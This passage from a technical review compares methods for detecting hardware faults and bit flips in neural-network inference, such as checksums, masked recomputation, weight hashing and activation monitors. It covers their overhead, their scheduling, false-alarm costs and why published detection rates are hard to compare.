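For x = 2, the correct y is 0.881, and both sides of the identity are 7.39. A laser pulse aimed at the chip can make it skip the instruction that negates x. The chip then computes y as 0.119, so the left side becomes 0.135, which no longer matches the right side, and the check raises an alarm. The chip calculates e⁻ˣ as a sum of many terms, and the check reuses these terms with different signs to get eˣ, which saves most of the extra work.

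A similar identity covers the function tanh. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the checker also computes ReLU(−x). Unless x is zero, one of the two results must be positive, so two zeros indicate a fault. This check catches a neuron whose output a fault has set to zero, but misses a positive output of the wrong size.

In simulations, the check detected 99.1% of single bit flips in the sigmoid calculation and 96.5% in the tanh calculation. For both functions, it detected about 93% of faults that skipped a whole term of the sum. These rates include harmless faults.

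The cost depends heavily on the platform:

| Platform | Function | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | sigmoid | 0.13% |
| Microcontroller | ReLU | 100% |
| FPGA | sigmoid | 29% |
| Small network in TensorFlow on a laptop GPU | sigmoid | 56% |
| Small network in TensorFlow on a laptop GPU | ReLU | 11% |

The TensorFlow figures cover the whole inference, while the others cover only the function. The sigmoid's overhead on the microcontroller is tiny partly because the unprotected version was extremely slow, taking 0.62 seconds. Ahmadi and colleagues state that MAED does not protect against bit flips in weights. The check takes the weighted sum as given, so it cannot detect an error in that sum.

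### Recomputing with random masks

Running a calculation twice reveals a glitch unless the same glitch hits both runs. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, describe a defence that makes the two runs use different numbers. To calculate ab + c, the chip draws a random number r, called a mask, and uses

ab + c = [(a + r)b + c] − rb

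The chip computes [(a + m) × b + c] − m × b twice, with a different mask m each time, and compares the results. If a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5, the mask 10 gives 57 − 40 and the mask 2 gives 25 − 8, both of which equal 17. If a repeated glitch forces the bracketed part to 127 both times, the results are 87 and 119, so the chip detects the fault, whereas two identical unmasked runs would both have given 127.

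The idea comes from cryptography. In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024), masked recomputation reduced faulty outputs under voltage glitches by about 95% on average.

Hommes and colleagues tested a masked version of a memory-copying routine with electromagnetic pulses. Of 500 attempts, 21.4% triggered the alarm, and no single fault bypassed the check. They examined the masked multiplication only in simulation and found eight pairs of instructions that would defeat the check if an attacker made the chip skip both.

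The protected multiplication needs ten instructions instead of one and twice as many registers, so Hommes and colleagues expect inference to be about ten times slower. Both masked runs read a and b from the same memory, so if either is a corrupted weight, both runs give the same wrong result. ABFT relies on the same property of multiplication but uses one check for a whole layer.

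## What checks add to inference time

A check can slow inference in five ways. It does extra arithmetic, reads extra data from memory, holds up other work until it finishes, takes up storage, and sets off a response each time it raises an alarm. Some published overhead figures include only the arithmetic, which often adds the least time on a GPU.

### Reading the weights

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory again. With a single user, each weight then takes part in just one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) gives the shortest possible time per token as

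time = size of the weights / memory bandwidth

where the bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory delivers per second. A bfloat16 weight takes up two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB. At a bandwidth of 1 TB/s, reading it takes 16 milliseconds.

Reading all the weights separately to compute their hashes takes another 16 milliseconds. Doing this for every token roughly doubles the memory traffic and the time per token. Spreading one full read over 1,000 tokens adds only 0.1%, but those tokens take 16 seconds to generate, so the checker finds a flipped bit after 8 seconds on average and 16 at worst.

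LM-Fix checks a language model by running a test prompt. Generating a 200-token answer reads the weights about 200 times, and a one-token test reads them once more, so the test should add about 0.5% to inference time. Tahmasivand and colleagues measured 0.3–0.7%. A ten-token test added only slightly more, 0.5–0.9%, because all ten tokens share one read.

Hashing must also keep up with memory reads. The Pearson hash in HASHTAG processes one byte at a time, and each table lookup needs the result of the previous one. If a lookup takes a nanosecond, a single hash over 16 GB takes 16 seconds. To finish in 16 milliseconds, the chip must split the weights into at least 1,000 blocks and hash them in parallel.

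### How batching changes the cost

A server can process many requests together, which is called batching. It then reads each weight once per step and uses it for every request. Each request also needs its own cache of keys and values, though, and the chip must read that too. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the minimum time per step for small batches as

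time = (batch size × cache size + size of the weights) / memory bandwidth

For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache of one request with 2,048 tokens takes up about 0.27 GB. At 1 TB/s, the formula gives:

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Extra time for a full read at every step | Full read per token produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 ms | 98% | 16 ms |
| 16 | 20.3 ms | 79% | 1 ms |
| 64 | 33.2 ms | 48% | 0.25 ms |

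In very large batches, arithmetic limits speed instead of memory reads. On Google's TPU v5e chip, this happens at about 240 tokens per step. Few services generate that many answers at once, but a single prompt of more than 240 tokens has the same effect because the model processes all its tokens together. While the chip processes a long prompt, extra memory reads can run alongside the arithmetic and add little time, but extra arithmetic slows it down.

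Storing data for the checks can also slow inference, because it leaves less memory for batching. A trusted copy of the weights takes up 16 GB of GPU memory, enough for the caches of about 60 requests. Without that space, the server may have to use smaller batches and produce fewer tokens per second. A few megabytes of signatures make no noticeable difference.

Real software is slower than these formulas suggest. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three language models at batch size one. Llama-3.1-8B reached 78% of the theoretical speed on NVIDIA's L4 GPU, but only 30% on the H100, which has eleven times the memory bandwidth. A full read of the weights at peak bandwidth would therefore add about 77% to the time per token on the L4 and 30% on the H100.

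Part of the lost time on the H100 is spent launching kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. When Chen recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it, another model ran 26% faster on the H100 and 3% faster on the L4. Such tuning increases a check's relative overhead, because the same 16 GB read takes up a larger share of a shorter step.

### Checking weights that the chip has already loaded

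A checker can avoid the second read by using the weights that the chip has just fetched for the network. It can add up each block of weights as it arrives and compare the total with a stored checksum. With one four-byte checksum for every block of 128 × 128 weights, the extra memory traffic in the example falls from 16 GB per token to 2 MB. The check requires about one addition for each of the 8 billion weights, but at batch size one the arithmetic units have spare capacity. It also covers the same bits that the network uses, so no weight can change between the check and the calculation.

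*Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) applied this principle to ABFT. A GPU divides a matrix multiplication among many threads, each of which computes a small part. In the paper's version of ABFT, every thread checks its own part using only values it has already loaded. This takes more arithmetic than one check for the whole layer, because several threads calculate the same sums, but it helped cut the overhead for a small video-analysis network from 17% to 4.6%.

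To avoid extra memory reads, each thread also recomputes the weight checksum from the weights it has just read, so the check misses corrupted weights. Kosaian and Rashmi accept this because they assume that ECC protects the memory. Storing checksums for each block would allow the check to detect corrupted weights with a few extra reads, but they did not test this.

Which version of ABFT is faster depends on the layer. The T4 GPU in Kosaian and Rashmi's tests can perform 203 operations in the time it needs to read one byte. The thread version's overhead was up to 6.5 times lower than the whole-layer version's for matrices that need fewer operations per byte than this, and up to 14 times higher for matrices that need more. The layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 range from 1 to 511 operations per byte, so they time both versions on each layer before deployment and keep the faster one.

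### Why operation counts mislead

In a layer with 4,096 neurons, ABFT with stored column sums adds one dot product (weighted sum) to the existing 4,096, which is 0.024% more arithmetic. Measured overheads are hundreds of times higher. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020) reports 6–23% for convolutions on GPUs. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites an average of 8.9% for FT-GEMM, a matrix multiplication program with built-in checksums. Altenbernd and colleagues measured about 6–13% on language models.

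Besides computing the extra dot product, the GPU has to add up the layer's outputs, which are spread over many threads, and compare the sum with the dot product. In the whole-layer version that Kosaian and Rashmi tested, this comparison runs as a separate kernel for each layer, and starting a kernel takes time however little work it does.

Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, measured the gaps between kernels on an H100 running Llama-3.2-1B. Even with a replayed launch sequence, the whole chip sat idle for about a microsecond between kernels. A model that takes just over a millisecond per token lost 50–100 microseconds to 80 such gaps. If a checker added one kernel after each of the four main matrix multiplications in all 16 layers, the 64 new gaps alone would add 5–6% to the time per token.

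That estimate assumes the network waits for each check. Designers can shorten the wait by building the summation into the multiplication kernel and running the comparison alongside the next layer. The gaps also take up a smaller share of the running time in a larger model, where each kernel runs longer. But *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) reports several hundred kernels in an ordinary decoding step, so the delays from checking each one would still add up.

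Merging all the kernels into one removes the gaps, but the parts of the chip then have to signal to each other when their results are ready. Qiang and colleagues found that making these signals reliable added 19 microseconds per token, or 73.5 when the chip was already loading the next weights. They suspect that the signals queue behind the memory traffic. A check that must pass before the next layer starts also needs such a signal. Without the safeguards that make the signals reliable, a checker could compare outdated values, as happened in a test that copied the signalling of one existing program.

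The fixed time each check takes also limits the savings from protecting only some layers. The layers that Huang and colleagues protect account for about 31% of the matrix arithmetic, but in Phi-3.5-mini they are two of the four matrix multiplications in each block. If the time per check hardly depends on layer size, protecting only these layers saves about half of the overhead, instead of the 69% it would save if checking time were proportional to the arithmetic.

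### Four schedules

The number of wrong answers a server can send before an alarm depends on when the check runs. The server in the batching example handles 64 requests at a time and takes 33 milliseconds per step. It needs about 6.6 seconds for an answer of 200 tokens, so it completes roughly ten answers per second. The table assumes that a full check takes 16 milliseconds and always detects a persistent fault.

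| Schedule | Added time | Answers that may leave before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, one full check per answer | 16% | None |
| Before release, one full check per second for all finished answers | 1.6% | None |
| In parallel, one full check per second, without holding answers back | 1.6% | Up to about 10 |
| In rotation, 1% of the weights per second | 0.016% | Up to 1,000, 500 on average |
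| In idle time, once a day after 18 busy hours | None during busy hours | Up to 648,000 |

Checking before release also delays the first word the user sees, which the percentages do not measure. Most chatbots display each word as soon as the model generates it. If the server holds the answer back, the user sees nothing for almost seven seconds and then receives all of it at once. The parallel schedule lets the words appear immediately, but users may also have read parts of the 64 unfinished answers before the alarm is raised.

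Data centres use similar schedules to test their chips for defects. Meta's *Silent errors* (2022) compared long tests run during maintenance with tests of a few hundred milliseconds run alongside normal work. The short tests found 70% of the faults in about 15 days, while the maintenance tests took about six months to find the same share. Another 23% of the faults showed up only in the maintenance tests and 7% only in the short ones, so Meta uses both.

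Meta (2025) reports that by 2025 the maintenance tests covered all machines every 45 to 60 days and the short tests covered them within days. At ten answers per second, a defective machine could give 39 million answers in 45 days. Meta also describes a monitor that learns the normal output range of every neuron, but considers its overhead high and suggests running it on a sample of inferences.

Testing in quiet periods also misses some defects. In the fleet described in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines and later tests found 29%. Checks built into the running services found another 10% that these tests had missed.

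### Scheduling checks and repairs around a deadline

A surveillance camera may have to process each image before the next one arrives. Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025), in *NAPER*, fit both checks and repairs into such deadlines. They store two networks with the same structure but separately trained weights θ₁ and θ₂, along with the sum of each pair of weights:

δ = θ₁ + θ₂

If the two networks' weights are 0.25 and 0.10, the stored sum is 0.35. A bit flip that turns 0.25 into −0.39 changes the actual sum to −0.29, which no longer matches the stored sum and so reveals the fault. A checksum for each network then shows which network has changed, and subtracting the intact weight from the stored sum restores the corrupted one (0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25). With floating-point weights, rounding in the stored sum could make the restored value slightly different from the original.

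The system works through each image as follows:

1. It checks the weights before running the networks.
2. If both networks are intact and there is enough time, it runs both and averages their outputs, which is more accurate than using either one alone.
3. If one network has a fault, it answers with the other.
4. It repairs the faulty network in the time left before the next image, and continues after later images if necessary.

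The system outputs an answer from a corrupted network only if the bit flips after the check. The repair fails if faults hit more than one of θ₁, θ₂ and δ in the same layer.

Rajagede and colleagues tested NAPER on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for edge devices, at four images per second. NAPER met every deadline while they injected random bit flips. A simpler system, which used checksums and reloaded damaged weights from disk, missed some deadlines during the reloads.

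The paper's main result is that NAPER runs 40% faster than triple redundancy, which compares three copies of a network. This figure does not measure how much slower NAPER is than an unprotected network. The checksum system was about as fast as NAPER on the small classifier MobileNet. On the ResNet classifiers, the checksum system needed less than 2% extra memory, compared with about 200% for NAPER. However, NAPER has higher accuracy and does not pause for repairs.

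Detection took up to 20 times as long as recovery. Since the check runs on every image and repairs are rare, a faster check would save far more time than a faster repair.

The scheduler uses the longest times observed in tests to decide whether a task fits. A task could still take longer, so the method suits cameras that can tolerate an occasional late result, and the abstract's claim of "guaranteed uninterrupted operation" is too strong. The method also needs too much memory for most language models. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 32 GB on top of its own 16 GB.

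### Locating the fault after an alarm

Once a check raises an alarm, the operator can reload the whole model or first find the damaged part. *BitFlipScope* describes two ways to find it in a language model.

The first works without a clean copy. Each block of the model adds its result F(h) to the values h that it receives. The software multiplies this contribution by a factor α and measures how the model's error on a set of test questions changes:

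output = h + α × F(h)

A small change in the factor α has little effect on the error if a block is intact. If the block is corrupted, the error rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when α is below 1, because α amplifies or dampens the damage. The software ranks the blocks by how strongly the error responds.

Testing eight factors on 32 blocks takes 256 passes through the model, and testing two takes 64. Each pass covers at least 64 questions, so if a question has 100 tokens, even testing two factors means processing about 400,000 tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would take about half a minute on a chip that performs 200 trillion operations per second. Reading a clean 16 GB copy of the model from a disk at 2 GB/s takes 8 seconds, so this search makes sense only if no clean copy is available.

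The method identified the right block in all eight single-block tests, four on each of two Llama models. On the smaller model, switching off that block raised accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the fault. On the larger model, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69% before the fault. All these faults were severe, and a subtle fault might not change the error enough to stand out.

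The second method compares the model with a clean copy. It finds the first block whose output differs, then the damaged part of that block. It then uses hashes to choose which weight tables to compare number by number. In one example, this reduced the number of comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million. Replacing the damaged table restored the original accuracy in every test.

The saving matters most when the clean copy is on a disk or across a network, because the system has to fetch only about 34 MB of bfloat16 weights for the final comparison. An operator who already stores a hash for each weight table could find the damaged table by reading the weights once, without running either model.

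Whichever method the operator chooses, they need to check the restored weights in the accelerator's memory, as Horvath and colleagues recommend for any newly loaded model. If the chip is defective, the operator has to find the faulty machine instead. Meta reports that an inference cluster is out of use until the machine is found, and that tracing small errors can take hundreds of engineers.

### What false alarms cost

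Even a low false alarm rate causes frequent alarms when a check runs thousands of times per second. Khosla set the ABFT threshold for one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. Llama-3.1-8B multiplies by 224 weight matrices in each step, so at 30 steps per second the example server performs about 6,700 checked multiplications per second. With Khosla's threshold, a false alarm would occur about every two and a half minutes, or 580 times a day. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about 1.7 per billion multiplications.

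The cost depends on the response:

time lost = false alarms per day × time per response

If the server reloads the model after every alarm and each reload takes 10 seconds, it loses about 1.6 hours a day, or 6.7% of its capacity. If it instead repeats the step and then checks the weights' hashes, each alarm takes about 50 milliseconds and the server loses half a minute a day.

A false alarm can recur when the server repeats the step. Khosla found that the tested GPU gave exactly the same results each time it repeated a calculation, so the rounding difference that caused the alarm would return. The server should therefore compare the two results. A transient fault is likely if they differ. If they agree and the hashes match, the alarm probably came from rounding, although a defect that always produces the same error would look identical. Running the step on another chip would distinguish rounding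 from such a defect.

In a fleet of 1,000 such servers, the operator would see about 580,000 false alarms a day. Meta estimates that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, so the fleet might contain a single defective GPU. To find it, the operator would have to look for a machine that raises alarms noticeably more often than the others.

### What an overhead figure must state

Two overhead figures are comparable only if both come with the following details:

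| Detail | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|
| Hardware | MAED's check of the sigmoid function added 0.13% on a microcontroller and 29% on an FPGA |
| Batch size | Altenbernd and colleagues' ABFT overhead of 6–13% is an average over batches of 1 to 64 requests, and it was much lower at 64 |
| Baseline | A 16-millisecond check adds 1.6% to an inference that takes a second, but 16% to one that takes a tenth of a second |
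| Share of the model covered | HASHTAG's overhead of less than 1% covers one to five layers of each network |
| Average or worst-case latency | One uninterrupted full read per 1,000 tokens adds 0.1% on average but doubles the wait for one of the tokens |

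## Sampling and signatures compared on the same faults and budget

Suppose a checker is allowed one extra dot product per inference in a layer with 4,096 neurons and 4,096 inputs. It can recheck one random neuron, or use stored column sums to predict the sum of the layer's outputs. Both options read 4,096 trusted numbers and perform 4,096 multiplications, though the checksum also adds up the outputs.

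If one neuron is corrupted, the recheck has a 1 in 4,096 chance (0.024%) of finding it on each inference. Detection takes 4,096 inferences on average, which is more than two minutes for a camera at 30 images per second. The checksum detects any corruption that changes the sum, so in exact arithmetic it catches a single wrong neuron on the first inference. It also needs only 4,096 stored numbers, while the recheck needs 16.8 million.

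Floating-point rounding makes a small fault easier to detect by rechecking the affected neuron than by checking a sum of outputs. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so rounding changes an output of this size by up to 0.004. Over 4,096 such outputs, the rounding errors typically add up to about 0.14. If a corrupted weight shifts one output by 0.1, the change can't be distinguished from rounding error in the sum. Rechecking that neuron would reveal the change, since 0.1 is about 25 times the largest rounding error in a single output, but only if the checker selects that neuron.

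### Five faults and four checks

The table below applies roughly the same budget to four checks on this layer. Three columns are calculated for INT8 weights and exact sums, assuming that every corrupted weight has a nonzero input:

- The recheck draws one neuron at random per inference.
- The checksum uses stored column sums.
- The hash check covers one neuron's weights per inference, in a fixed shuffled order. A four-byte hash per neuron takes up 16 KB.

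The measurements in the activation column come from Sateesan and Dushku, whose monitor, TERMon, compares eight features with their normal ranges. Finding the largest of 4,096 activations takes about 4,096 comparisons, so checking one such feature would fit the budget.

| Fault | Sampled recheck (calculated) | Activation ranges (measured) | Stored checksum (calculated) | Weight hash (calculated) |
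|---|---|---|---|---|
| One high-order weight bit | 0.024% per inference; 4,096 inferences on average | 67–100% of inferences flagged if accuracy collapses; first flag after 1–1.5 on average | Certain; first inference | Certain; 2,048 inferences on average |
| One low-order weight bit | 0.024% per inference; 4,096 on average | 1% flagged, the same as without a fault | Certain; first inference | Certain; 2,048 on average |
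| Ten weights in ten neurons | 0.24% per inference; 410 on average | 1% flagged in two models, 100% in a third | First inference, unless the errors cancel | Almost certain; 372 on average |
| Block of 64 × 64 weights | 1.6% per inference; 64 on average | Not tested; 81–100% flagged after 500 scattered flips | First inference, unless the errors cancel | Almost certain; 63 on average |
| Transient error in one neuron | 0.024%, with no second chance | Not tested | Certain; same inference | Never |

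The measurements are the closest available but not exact matches. Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits throughout a small network with 32-bit floating-point weights. The first row uses every model that lost accuracy, regardless of how many bits had flipped. Ranges work less well for integer weights, as the 8-bit classifier discussed earlier shows.

The "first inference" entries also depend on exact arithmetic. In Khosla's bfloat16 test, a checksum missed about a quarter of single exponent flips.

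When ten weights or a block are corrupted, the recheck and the hash take almost the same time to detect the fault, because both check one neuron per inference. When a single weight is corrupted, the hash is twice as fast, but only because it checks the neurons in turn instead of at random. The checksum is much faster because one sum covers all the neurons.

However, methods that use the same amount of arithmetic can take different amounts of time. In the test by Liu and colleagues, randomly monitoring half the neurons in ResNet-20 added 161% to the inference time. If the added time scales with the number of neurons monitored, a 6% overhead allows checking about 2% of them, enough to find a single corrupted neuron after about 54 inferences. Six percent is the low end of the overhead that Altenbernd and colleagues measured for checksums on language models. The comparison is rough because the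 networks and GPUs differ, but the checksum probably still performs much better when the arithmetic is exact.

### Which part to check, and how

The contrast between "random" and "signature" mixes two separate choices. One is which part of the network to check, such as all of it, a random or rotating part, or the most sensitive layers. The other is how to check it, for example by recomputing it, comparing sums or hashing the weights. The hash column above already combines a signature with partial coverage.

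Checksums of the computation can also test one random group of neurons per inference, if the designer splits the 4,096 neurons into groups and stores the column sums for each group. A recheck is a checksum with one neuron per group. The table is for the bfloat16 outputs from the opening example, with totals calculated in higher precision and an alarm threshold of six standard deviations of the rounding error.

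| Neurons per group | Trusted numbers stored | Average wait (inferences) | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a recheck) | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 0.014 |
| 64 | 262,144 | 64 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 (the whole layer) | 4,096 | 1 | 0.87 |

All three options use one dot product per inference. An error of 0.2 in one output is too small for the whole-layer sum to detect reliably. Checking groups of 64 outputs detects it after 64 inferences on average, compared with 4,096 for rechecking single outputs. Checking the groups in turn reduces the average to about 32. Medium-sized groups therefore suit floating-point layers where moderate errors matter, while a single sum is better for integer layers.

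Sampling layers could also expose a defective chip. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that a hardware fault may persist through many computations, so protecting a few well-chosen layers could be enough to find it. If a checksum covers a random tenth of the layers and the chip makes 30 independent errors large enough to detect, there is a 96% chance that at least one falls in a covered layer.

Checking only the most sensitive part of a network is riskier when there is an attacker. Liu and colleagues ran the same attack on ResNet-20 three times, with different input data and 20 bit flips each time. No layer received a flip in all three runs. HASHTAG hashes only a few layers, and whether they are the right ones therefore depends on how well the designer's test attacks represent the real one.

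The effects of random computation errors may be more predictable. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) injected errors into the language models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B and found that the last multiplications in each block's attention and feed-forward steps were especially sensitive. Huang and colleagues chose the same two places in Phi-3.5-mini for their selective checksums because of the layers' shape. Xie and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the normalization step that follows, which rescales all of a token's values by their average and spread. One huge error distorts both, which changes every value. Both studies support protecting the same layers, though for different reasons.

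A signature can also group weights at random. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects the top bits of weights in sensitive layers with an error-correcting code. Each codeword covers a small group of weights and can repair a limited number of bit flips. If neighbouring weights share a codeword, an attacker who concentrates flips in one place can exceed that limit. *SANAI* therefore assigns weights to codewords in a secret random order.

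In a test with 500 chosen bit flips, grouping neighbouring weights left 9 to 49 codewords with too many errors to repair, while random grouping left none in five of six settings. On ResNet-18, the repair raised accuracy from 10.1% to 94.9%. This method checks every protected weight whenever the accelerator loads it, whereas random sampling checks only some weights.

SANAI needs no extra memory because it hides its check bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers. In its main fault model, errors affect only the protected layers and leave the hidden bits intact. An attacker could corrupt those bits too, but the paper reports that an attacker who knows the code needs 23 times as many errors to do the same damage.

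### Letting one check trigger another

An activation monitor can trigger a full hash of the weights. TERMon flags 1.03% of clean inferences. If the hash takes as long as one inference, running it after every flag adds about 1% to the average inference time.

TERMon flagged even the least-detected harmful fault on 66.5% of inferences, so the first full hash would confirm that fault after 1.5 inferences on average. A rotating hash with the same 1% budget would take about 50 inferences to find it. A harmless flip doesn't raise the flag rate, but false alarms also trigger full hashes. If false alarms are randomly spread, one of these hashes would reveal the flip after about 97 inferences on average. The same applies to a flip that an attacker chooses to stay within the normal ranges.

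The added time depends on the inputs, and would rise to about 15% in heavy artificial fog because TERMon would raise more flags. A hash cannot detect a transient fault after it has passed, so the system would also have to repeat the inference.

For future work, Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest a two-stage version of their test-prompt method. A low-compute checksum would run on the first layers, and a deeper test would follow only if the checksum found an anomaly. If the checksum covers only the weights of those layers, a flip in a later layer will never trigger the deeper test, so the system would still need occasional deep tests when the checksum finds nothing.

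Two checks can instead run side by side, with either able to raise the alarm. If they miss faults independently, their miss rates multiply, so two checks that each miss 20% of faults together miss 4%. Their false alarm rates roughly add. The gain is smaller when both checks miss the same kind of fault.

*TrainSDC* (2026) uses this approach to detect computation errors while language models train. It recomputes part of the attention step and uses a range check elsewhere. In tests on two small models, the recomputation caught every error injected directly into the part it covers. Together, the two checks caught 41–43% of all faults when ten values were wrong at a time, and 78–86% when 100,000 were. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean training steps. Overall performance therefore depends heavily on errors outside the recomputed part.

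### Should a harmless flip raise an alarm?

An integrity check such as a hash detects every change in the weights it covers, even a flip in the lowest bit that doesn't affect any of the network's answers. A behavioural monitor such as TERMon mainly detects changes that affect the network's activity, so the better choice depends on what the alarm is for.

One reason to report every change is that a harmless flip may be the first sign of an attack or a failing memory chip. Such a warning would leave plenty of time to respond in an experiment cited by Tahmasivand and colleagues, where it took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip in GPU memory. It would leave almost no time in an attack on ordinary memory cited by Liu and colleagues, which ruined a network with 13 flips within 66 seconds.

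Showing that a flip is harmless is also difficult. Tahmasivand and colleagues call the flips that their test missed "silent safe bit-flips", but they judged safety by perplexity, an average that can hide errors on a few prompts. Some attacks are designed to cause such errors, changing the answers for one class of images while leaving accuracy on the others almost unchanged.

The number of errors a machine makes also poorly predicts the harm they do. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further on specific tasks) on 15 defective machines. One machine got only about two in a billion attention outputs wrong in a separate test, yet two of the six models fine-tuned on it ended with an accuracy of 0%. The machine with the most errors, which got about 3% of these outputs wrong, produced models about as accurate as those from a healthy machine. Errors can accumulate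 during training in a way they don't during inference, but the result is still a reason to take a defective chip out of service before it does visible harm.

The argument against reporting every fault is that responding takes resources. Sateesan and Dushku argue that integrity checks suit systems that can recover using few resources, which satellites and remote sensors often can't do.

Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about computation errors. An ordinary checksum triggers a recovery after every error it detects, even though language models tolerate many of these errors. Their checksum circuit also estimates how many errors occurred and how large they were. Most parts of the model tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious damage. The two sensitive parts tolerated only small errors, though they could tolerate many of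 them.

Xie and colleagues' system starts a recovery only when the combination is dangerous. With the chip running at reduced voltage, it cut the increase in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 and used up to 35.8% less energy than existing methods. They studied transient errors and assumed that error-correcting memory protects the weights. Their argument is weaker for a corrupted weight, because it affects every later inference and other weights may also become corrupted.

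If the operator ignores a known change to a group of weights, the group no longer matches its hash, so its alarm stays on and cannot signal a second change. The operator can store the altered group's hash as a temporary reference, but must keep the original hash for the eventual repair.

For stored weights, the best compromise is probably to record every change and respond faster to those likely to do more harm. A server can replace one damaged block immediately, while a satellite can wait for its next contact with the ground. For floating-point arithmetic, reporting every error is not possible because of rounding.

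### Experiments on the same faults

Few experiments test sampling and signatures on identical faults. Liu and colleagues come closest, comparing random monitoring with checksums on decoys, as described earlier. But they planted the decoys to attract the attacks, so the result mainly reflects the choice of neurons. To compare the checking methods, they would also have had to recompute the decoys and apply checksums to random neurons.

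They did test the effect of planting the decoys. When they instead relied on neurons that were naturally very active, far fewer of the attackers' flips landed on the chosen neurons.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method, NeuroPots, with weight encoding and with DeepAttest, which embeds a signature in randomly selected weights. They thought random weights would almost never include the few that an attack changes, so they had DeepAttest use the sensitive weights chosen by weight encoding. NeuroPots still detected more attacks than either method and took far less time. The change to DeepAttest makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out random selection, which would have been the most informative test here.

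Altenbernd and colleagues tested checksums and output limits under the same fault-injection procedure. They recorded whether each fault changed the generated text and whether the check detected it. Recording both makes it possible to calculate detection rates for all faults and for harmful ones.

The test was also repeated without the key-value cache, so the model recalculated keys and values for every token. The checks were the same, but fewer faults changed the text and fewer harmful faults went undetected. The number of harmful faults a check misses can therefore depend on how the server runs the model.

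Ma and colleagues used real defects, but the faults probably differed between the checksum run and the comparison with a healthy machine. The only machine that triggered frequent checksum alarms had shown very few errors in that comparison, about 65 wrong attention outputs per trillion. The two machines with the most errors in the comparison triggered few alarms or none.

No published experiment appears to compare a sampled recheck, activation ranges, a stored checksum and a weight hash on one set of faults.

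### Why published rates cannot be ranked

Published detection rates differ in what they count and in which faults the researchers injected. In *TrainSDC*, the rate for one model doubled from 43% to 86% when the faults were larger, with more values wrong. To save time, *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) focused on flips in the sign and exponent bits, which are 9 of the bits in a 32-bit number. A check that catches 90% of flips in those bits and none elsewhere would score 90% in a test limited to them, but only about 25% if all bits were equally likely to flip.

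| Source | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tahmasivand and colleagues | 91–99.8% | Random single flips in weights, including harmless ones |
| Sateesan and Dushku | 66.5–100% | Inferences flagged in models that lost accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | Attacks, each with several chosen flips |
| Titopoulos and colleagues | 96.9–98.9% | Random single flips in an accelerator's registers, including harmless ones |
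| Huang and colleagues | 80–90% | Accuracy loss prevented |
| *TrainSDC* | 41–86% | Computation faults in training, by number of wrong values |

The alarm threshold also affects the result. Titopoulos and colleagues counted a fault as detected if the two sums differed by more than 10⁻⁶, while Khosla's threshold for bfloat16 corresponded to a difference of about 13. The tests used numbers of different sizes, but a checksum that can flag a difference of a millionth will detect more faults than one that has to allow for coarse rounding.

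Even two rates for the same check can look incompatible. RADAR, the two-bit checksum by Li and colleagues, detects about 25% of random single flips when all bit positions are equally likely. If ten such flips hit ten different groups, it detects at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

A paper that counts flips would report 25%, and one that counts ten-flip faults would report 94%.
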